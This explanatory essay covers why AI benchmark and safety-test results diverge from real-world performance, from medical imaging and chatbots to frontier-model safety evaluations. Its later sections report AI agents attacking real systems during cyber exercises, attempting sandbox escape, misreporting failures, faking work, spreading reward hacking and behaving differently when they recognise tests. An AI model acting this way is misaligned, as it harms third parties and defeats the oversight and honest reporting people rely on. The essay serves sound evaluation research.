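Recalls are a poor guide to how often AI devices lose accuracy, because someone first has to notice the fault and trace it to the device. There may be few recalls because devices work well or because few people are checking. At a clinic that screens 1,000 people a year for an eye disease with 4% prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would raise the number of missed patients from two to six. The four extra patients would get a negative result, and perhaps nobody would connect their later loss of sight with the software.

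Reports from hospitals could fill part of this gap. In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) extended its problem-reporting network to cover AI errors in patient care and called for more data on them. Like recalls, though, such reports depend on someone noticing the problem.

Koch and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to track a device's performance throughout its life, investigate problems and tell the authorities when they take corrective action.

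In the United States, the FDA has mostly issued recommendations and questions. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance advises makers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. In August 2025 the agency updated its guidance for makers who want advance approval for planned software changes. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the update procedures should include how often the maker will check performance, what result will trigger action and how the maker will return to the earlier version.

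The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that makers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks hospitals and companies how they measure performance in use, where they get their data and what prompts them to investigate further. It also says that it is for discussion only and does not propose any policy.

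In April 2026, an FDA official said the agency planned to finalize the January 2025 draft, according to MedTech Dive. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, whose topics also include monitoring. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists guidance on AI among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

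The FDA has also started to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Two weeks earlier, it was looking for American hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect a failure and who may take a device offline.

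## General-purpose models in exams and in real use

Retinal and cervical imaging systems lost accuracy on cameras and patients that their training images did not cover. If narrow training data caused those losses, the much broader data behind general-purpose models might prevent them. Doctors can test this by writing cases with known answers and comparing how well a model does when given the full text of a case with how well a person does with the model's help.

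### Chatbots as medical advisers

A team at the University of Oxford made this comparison in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). The task was to identify the likely condition and choose the right next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

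The team first gave scenarios covering ten conditions directly to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the language models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right next step just over 56% of the time.

The team then recruited 1,298 people, chosen to resemble the adult population of the UK. It randomly assigned each person to use one of the three models or to join a control group that could use any other method. People with a chatbot identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right next step about 44% of the time. Most of the control group used a search engine, and those people identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

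The score for conditions fell by about 60 points, and the score for next steps fell by about 12. The score for next steps may have fallen less partly because a person can decide to go to hospital without knowing the diagnosis, and can guess correctly from a short list.

It is less certain that people did worse with chatbots than with search engines. One part of the press release says they did, but another says only that people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that the difference in identifying conditions was statistically meaningful. But if the 40% covers only people who chose to search, they may have differed from the people assigned to a chatbot. The safer conclusion is that access to a model with a 95% exam score gave people no measurable advantage.

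### The shift is in the user

The medical facts and correct answer for each case were the same in both parts of the study, but the model received different text. In the exam it received a doctor's complete description, and in use it received whatever a member of the public thought to type. In the Thai clinics, the nurse took the picture and the system read it. A chatbot's user has to describe the case, which is the equivalent of taking the picture, and also interpret the result.

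Two volunteers given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised seeking immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal for a real patient. Only the first volunteer mentioned that the pain began suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, but a careful doctor would have asked the second how the headache started.

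Information was also lost between the model's reply and the user's final answer. Bean and colleagues found that models often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. The right fix depends on where the loss occurs. Suppose a model names the right condition in 70% of conversations and half of those users accept it, for a final score of 35%. The score would be about the same if the model named the condition in only 39% of conversations and 90% of those users accepted it. In the first case developers should make the advice clearer, and in the second they should make the model ask more questions.

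Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found cases of users giving incomplete information and of models giving misleading answers. A sample of 30 is enough to show that these problems exist but too small to estimate precisely how common they are. If 15 of the 30 conversations had a given fault, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

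To save money, developers often replace the human user with a second AI model that plays the patient. In the Oxford study, neither these simulated conversations nor standard benchmarks predicted the difficulties people had. Salisbury, a doctor, suggests in the column *AI medical chatbots* (2026) that this is because real patients don't know which symptoms are important, so they leave out relevant ones and add distracting ones. Salisbury also says that the chatbots tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

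Salisbury objects to describing the result as a failure by the humans, since working out what to ask is part of a doctor's job. A written case already includes the information a doctor would have to ask for, so it can measure a model's medical knowledge fairly and still leave out a skill the model needs as an adviser. The 95% is more relevant if the product is meant for doctors who will enter a full history, and the 35% is more relevant if it is meant for the general public.

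The Oxford study was itself a simulation, because the volunteers acted out a scenario and did not have the symptoms. People in pain might describe their symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse. The control group was also acting, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either group's figure is as an estimate of what happens at home.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) evaluated chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask, but did not test what people did with the advice. Doctors reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. Depending on the chatbot, they rated 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers as problematic and 5% to 13% as unsafe. Poor communication by users therefore cannot be the only cause of bad results.

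### Answering image questions without the image

Developers often test general-purpose models on multiple-choice medical questions that pair a short case description with a picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models such questions and then removed the pictures. The score of GPT-5, one of the leading models at the time, fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from another journal, JAMA. Most of the JAMA questions must have been answerable from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read images.

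The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. Many asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Random guessing among the five options would score 20%, or 35 correct answers. Without the pictures, GPT-5 answered 66 correctly (37.7%), far too many to be luck. Three of the other models scored between 33.7% and 37.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which was the most sensible response but counted as an error.

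These models had learned shortcuts from the answer options, much as the chest X-ray classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with diagnoses taken from other questions, and GPT-5's score without pictures fell steadily to 20% as they replaced one, two, three and then all four. So the model was using the wrong options to find the right one. It might have remembered sets of options from quizzes published online, or it might have learned how examiners choose wrong answers to resemble the right one. The experiment does not show which, but neither would help in a clinic, where patients do not come with a list of five possible diagnoses.

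A model that scores above chance without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. With pictures, GPT-5 scored 66.3% on the same questions. Suppose that for each question it either reads the picture well enough to answer correctly or does as well as it would without one. Then it read about 46% of the pictures successfully. If we wrongly assumed that it otherwise guessed at random, we would estimate 58%.

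In a further test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle reliance on learned links between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and got almost every swapped question wrong. The result is better evidence that GPT-5 often used the picture and often misread it. They acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder.

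Their test of shuffled options is weaker evidence. Without pictures, shuffling reduced GPT-5's score by ten questions out of 175, which they attribute to reliance on the position of the answers. With pictures, shuffling raised its score by eight, which they suggest may be random variation, but the drop of ten could be too.

### The same answer with or without the X-ray

Testers often check reliability by rewording a question and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) combined this check with removing the image. They tested five versions of two specialised medical models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether there was fluid around the lung.

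LLaVA-Rad gave the most consistent answers, on a Spanish collection. For 98.5% of the questions, its answer stayed the same when the researchers reworded the question and when they removed the X-ray. Its accuracy was 82.6%, only slightly above the 81% it would have scored by always answering "yes". The researchers also trained another model, MedGemma, to answer reworded questions consistently. On 98 questions from an American collection, the share with inconsistent answers fell from 42.9% to 4.1%, but the share with answers that were consistent and unaffected by removing the X-ray rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. As with the cervical classifier's repeat photographs, consistency was weak evidence that the model was reading the image correctly.

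Sadanandan and Behzadan call such answers "dangerous", but the label also covers some good answers. On the Spanish collection, a model that read every X-ray perfectly and said "yes" when it had none would give the same answer without the X-ray 81% of the time, so 81% of its answers would count as dangerous. On a collection with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the figure would be 50%. LLaVA-Rad's figure was 98.5% on the Spanish collection, well above the perfect reader's 81%. On the nearly balanced American collection it was 65.4%, also above the perfect reader's rate of about 50%, though this result comes from only 78 questions. The test takes little effort and is worth running, as long as testers compare the result with what a perfect reader would get. The models tested were small and specialised, so their results do not show how often a frontier model has the same fault.

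### Office work and freelance projects

Outside medicine, the research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on tasks from its staff's own work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. For the work tests, staff grade a model's output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the model.

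*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first round. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An examiner who checked only whether the report was finished might have missed this.

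The next versions of the two models again scored about the same on the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. A manager at Epoch who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either of the two leaders, although Claude Fable 5.2 was considerably more useful there.

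The October round doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is generally better at real work, because it had only 11 tasks, and two near-total failures by one model could produce most of a 17-point gap. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. Even the benchmarks behind Epoch's index rank models differently. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. Buyers need to test models on their own kind of work for the same reason that clinics need to test imaging AI on their own patients.

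The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half the projects took a human professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects where human reviewers think a reasonable client would accept its work.

| Date | Best score | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
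| July 2026 | 16.1% | 39 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, gives the first two scores. Anthropic published the third when it released Claude Fable 5.2. The claim that models which passed professional exams could do almost no paid freelance work was reasonable in October 2025 but badly out of date thirteen months later.

Better models account for only part of the rise. By July, the agents had software in which a second copy of the model acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, also had a spending limit of $150 a project, against $50 for the others. Such scores therefore depend on the software and budget as well as the model, just as a retinal system's accuracy depends on the camera and referral rule as well as the neural network. A company that uses the same model with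 a smaller budget may get worse results.

### Three causes of a gap

A model can score well on an exam and still do poorly in real use for at least three reasons. The exam questions may not be representative of the job, so they measure a different skill from the one it requires. The questions or answers may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Or the exam may fairly represent one real setting, but the model does worse in another because of distribution shift.

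The first and third causes overlap because an unrepresentative exam always differs from real use. Separating them is still useful, since a better exam can remove the first in advance, but the third can appear after any exam. A tester could separate them with four sets of questions. The scores below are invented.

| Questions | Score | Likely cause of the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Published exam | 95% | |
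| New questions, written to the same rules after the model's training ended | 88% | Contamination |
| Random sample of real requests at one site | 65% | Unrepresentative questions |
| Random sample of real requests at another site | 58% | Shift between sites |

The second set has to be as hard as the first. The tester can check this by giving both to people who have seen neither. The third and fourth need experts to decide what a good answer would have been. None of the studies described here used all four sets, but their designs rule out some explanations.

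The Oxford scores fell because the inputs changed and because the study scored the person's final decision instead of the model's answer. Contamination cannot explain the fall, since the study tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without human users. The image-removal tests mainly show that the questions are unrepresentative. Contamination may also have contributed to those results, since many of the questions are publicly available, but Gu and colleagues raise this as a possibility without demonstrating it.

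For office work, Hong and colleagues blame benchmarks that cover only tasks with easily graded answers, and developers who train models to do well on those benchmarks. Such training lies between the first two causes. It raises a model's score faster than its usefulness, even if the model has never seen the actual questions.

A benchmark can also contain mistakes. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch's latest reviews judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not judge four others because they provided too little information. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but a buyer could not have told from the scores which of them was sound.

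The grader may be unreliable too. The Remote Labor Index tried using AI models to judge the freelance work because human reviewers are expensive. It calibrated these judges on older agents. On newer agents, the judges put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the 6.3% that human reviewers found. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included a faked picture of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model. So the automatic graders also failed under distribution shift, because the newer agents produced more convincing work.

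### Whether newer models narrow the gap

There is good evidence that some weaknesses are disappearing. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones even under their stress tests. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four later models on 100 medical exam questions and found that shuffling the options changed accuracy by at most five points for three of them. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Fable 5.2 then scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's work tests, assuming the tasks and grading in the two rounds were comparable. Mollick (2026), who used Fable 5.2 before its release, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

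Epoch removes tasks that models can do, which also makes progress look slower than it is. If a model scores 100% on two of 11 tasks and averages 65% on the other nine, its average over all 11 is 71%, but removing the two it has mastered lowers the reported average to 65%.

The weakness that mattered most in the Oxford study has been harder to fix. Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message to test whether the models would notice the missing information. In a blinded sample of 50 answers, the stricter of two independent clinicians judged only 52% appropriate and the rest too confident, given what the user had said. AI judges passed between 66% and 84% of the same answers, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the problem.

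The deletions were crude, which limits what the result can show. The sample drew on 33 different messages, of which 14 were still answerable after the cut and seven were about rewriting or administration rather than a medical decision. But when Afrasyab kept only the answers to medical questions that had lost important information, the same clinician's figure was no better, at 46%. Current models may do better than these four, which date from mid-2026 or earlier.

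More medical knowledge would not have helped the models much in the Oxford study, because they already identified 95% of the conditions. Asking users better questions might help, and developers can train models to do that. The three models in the study date from 2024, so its 35% result is a poor estimate for a chatbot of late 2026. Mahdi plans to repeat the work over time and in other languages. A new trial with about 385 people in each group and one case per person would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40%, the rate for people using a search engine, to 50% with a chatbot.

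## Safety tests of frontier models and behaviour outside the tests

Medical exams and work benchmarks measure how useful a model is, while safety tests before release assess how much harm it could do. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, and behaviour tests measure what it tends to do.

### What a capability test can prove

In a common cybersecurity test called "capture the flag", testers give the model a fictional scenario and a target computer and ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. If the model returns the flag and nobody leaked it, the model has the skills the exercise requires.

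A model's failure at a task in testing proves much less about its abilities than a success does. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail 82% of the time, but 200 attempts will almost certainly include a success. A better prompt, more tools or a larger budget might also raise the success rate. Testers try to get the model's best performance, but they can't show that nobody else will get better results.

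OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. "With the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

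A conclusion that a model has a capability holds up better under distribution shift than a claim that the model is safe. One success shows that the capability exists, and that remains true in a new setting, although the model may fail against other targets. A claim of safety has to hold for every user, tool and request.

Once a model has a dangerous capability, the case for release depends on its safeguards. OpenAI reports in its test summary that GPT-6 Astra, the released model, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes from stored tests and from attacks by internal and external testers. It supports comparing the two models under those attacks, but it does not put an upper limit on how often new attacks will succeed.

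### How testers measure behaviour

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Anthropic tests a model's behaviour using a second AI model as an auditor. The auditor simulates the tested model's environment, including the replies of computers and people, and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model then grades the transcript. In one set of tests, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each and scored the tested model's reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

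The result is a rate or an average score for those scenarios. Sixty runs would more likely than not miss a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time. They also cover only 12 scenarios, so repeating them would provide little evidence about behaviour in others.

After a model is released, at least five things can differ from the test: the tools it can use, the length of its tasks, the people who give it instructions, the other AI agents it works with, and the software around it. The Oxford chatbot study showed how much users can matter. Some of the clearest evidence on tools and task length comes from tests that went wrong.

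### Exercises that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error by the outside company that built the exercises had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

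In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic wrote in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that claim.

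Two experiments changed Anthropic's view. In the first, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. In the second, it edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish its task.

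The company suggests that training may contribute to this bias, because many training environments are simulations. The right conclusion depends on how common real systems are, just as positive predictive value depends on how common a disease is. Suppose 1% of the environments a model has encountered were real, and a clue is 20 times as common in real environments as in simulated ones. After seeing the clue, the model should estimate only a 17% chance that its environment is real. But a low starting estimate cannot be the whole explanation, because the fresh copies had the same training and interpreted the same outputs differently.

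Another of the models, an internal research model, eventually identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the re-runs. A tester who had seen only the original run might have recorded the stop as reliable good behaviour.

Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The company has since built such an exercise, along with others in which a model cannot finish its task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment that is supposed to contain it. The results were as follows:

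| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the impossible exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 did worse on the sandbox test. A tester who used only the sandbox test would have thought Mythos 5.1 nearly perfect. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, and eight models are too few to rule out a real correlation, but these figures don't support using one test to predict how models will rank on the other.

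The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In ordinary exercises, such behaviour was rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At this rate, a random sample of 3,000 runs would contain no such incident 88% of the time. A model that rarely misbehaves on average, but does so very often under particular conditions, resembles the theoretical case of a system that fails only on one rare kind of image.

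The incidents also suggest that short tests can miss problems. The internal research model began approaching neighbouring systems at action 764, and Opus 4.7 first found the real company's system at action 1,816. A test limited to 500 actions would have ended before either event. A longer run also provides more opportunities for harm, so the incidents do not show that long tasks make models more reckless. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a run of 2,000 actions would have an 18% chance of causing harm at least once.

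This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests. Most came from Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the institute's incident with Mythos 5, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Two separate organisations therefore saw similar behaviour from the same model. Ranking the two companies' models would require the number of runs for each as well as these counts.

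The software around a model can also make ordinary use safer than the test, so a company that removes or replaces a safety filter changes the risk even if the model stays the same. As is usual in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in its products. Anthropic later applied those filters to the transcripts of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. A more general filter, which checks an agent's actions one by one, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

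Anthropic investigated its own models, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

### One agent or a team

Developers mostly test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use several together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy managed the team and split the work among eight programmers.

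In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a sensitivity of at least 95% and an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the cost limit allowed a program to treat at most 14, which capped sensitivity at 50%.

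In the other programming task, the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting many views. These goals also conflicted. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The team's safety score differed from the single agent's by these amounts:

| Model | Sepsis program, percentage points | News recommender, percentage points |
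|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So neither a good single-agent result nor a good team result on a different task predicted how a team would do.

Programs that missed more sepsis also cost less, so a lower score here reflects a different compromise between sensitivity and cost. If single agents tended to prioritize sensitivity and teams tended to prioritize cost, that would produce such a gap. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, which is reasonable for a fatal illness, but a hospital might want to set the balance itself.

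The transcripts suggest why the compromise changed. The Mythos Preview teams each had nine agents that could have tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it, but they were less likely to do so than a single agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix.

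The adjustment does not prove that these behaviours caused the gap. The AI model that labelled the transcripts was given each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers' changes to the teams are stronger evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised sensitivity on the sepsis task by an average of 26 points. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems.

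The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. It shows that tests of single agents can be badly misleading about teams, but not how often this happens.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, with some further tests on open models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and failed correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass.

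When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The share was 94% among agents in teams whose shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code. It was 4% when the record showed only honest work.

The comparison between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of company, because the team instructions also contained a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated (44%), compared with 4 of 68 without it. A better comparison keeps the sentence constant and varies only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

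| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large. Agents may take the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission, or they may learn how to cheat from the teammate's code. Both seem to play a part. When Vaid kept the code the same and added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation, though 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway, so catching a cheat did not stop others from learning the method.

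The cheating partly carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Clearing the conversation between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect.

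Warnings helped too. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task or the version. Most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with one faulty test. They show that agents' behaviour can change sharply around other agents, but not how often a first cheat appears in ordinary teams.

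### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models, unlike retinal AI systems, can sometimes detect that they are being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Patients and cameras also do not behave differently because a retinal system is under test.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often its written reasoning mentions a test, but this misses anything the model does not write down. Researchers can also show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones, ask it which are tests, and report an AUROC, as for any other classifier. Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To measure that, researchers have to change the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same.

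Reports of evaluation awareness are now common. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests, shows it to be "remarkably aware of being evaluated". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. It found that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Another news report, *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, quotes the review's conclusion that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct".

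Transformer raises the concern that GPT-6 Astra might behave well because it knows it is being tested. Test awareness alone does not show this, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

In Anthropic's replications, the effect seemed to run the other way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where their reasoning described the environment as simulated. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it will be in use, as two invented models show:

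| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs when it thinks it is in a test | 0% | 50% |
| Harmful runs when it thinks the setting is real | 10% | 0% |
| Tests it recognises as tests | 95% | 66% |
| Real tasks it mistakes for tests | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful runs in testing | 0.5% | 33% |
| Harmful runs in use | 9.8% | 1% |

A developer who compared only the test results would choose the more dangerous model. Model B is still a concern because its safety in use depends on it rarely mistaking a real task for a test, the mistake described in Mythos 5's reasoning.

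The evidence for this pattern in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is also uncertain, because it relies on what the models wrote about their surroundings. Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5's statements did not reliably explain its actions. A model that has already chosen a harmful action may call the environment fake to justify it. If so, a more realistic test would not necessarily prevent the harm. The editing experiment on Mythos 5 is consistent with this, since clearer signs that the environment was real changed the model's stated concern more than its actions.

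Anthropic also acknowledges that a model in one of these replications is correct when it concludes that it is in a simulation. A fake internet that can fool a capable model is hard to build, and the people the auditor invents sometimes write like an AI.

### When tests gave warning

Anthropic's earlier tests had revealed milder forms of the same faults. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials in ways that Anthropic considered reckless. The tests showed the kind of misbehaviour that appeared in the incidents, but not its severity.

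Tests before release also gave a weak warning about Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic had trained two versions, but trained only one of them on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on the ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A larger test before release might have shown a clearer difference between the two versions.

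Testers can sometimes forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. The 3/n rule uses only the number of failures, but testers can also measure how close a model came to failing. For each prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, either by running the prompt many times or from the probabilities the model gives to each possible word. To make the forecast, they track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add prompts.

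In an invented example, the most dangerous of 10 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer. The most dangerous of 100 has a 1 in a million chance, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Asking each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But if the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10 million prompts would have a 10% chance of producing one, and asking each of the 10 million once would produce one or two on average.

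The forecast assumes that the pattern continues and that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. A forecast based only on exercises that had a permitted solution could not have predicted what Mythos 5 would do when no permitted solution existed.

### A release that tests stopped

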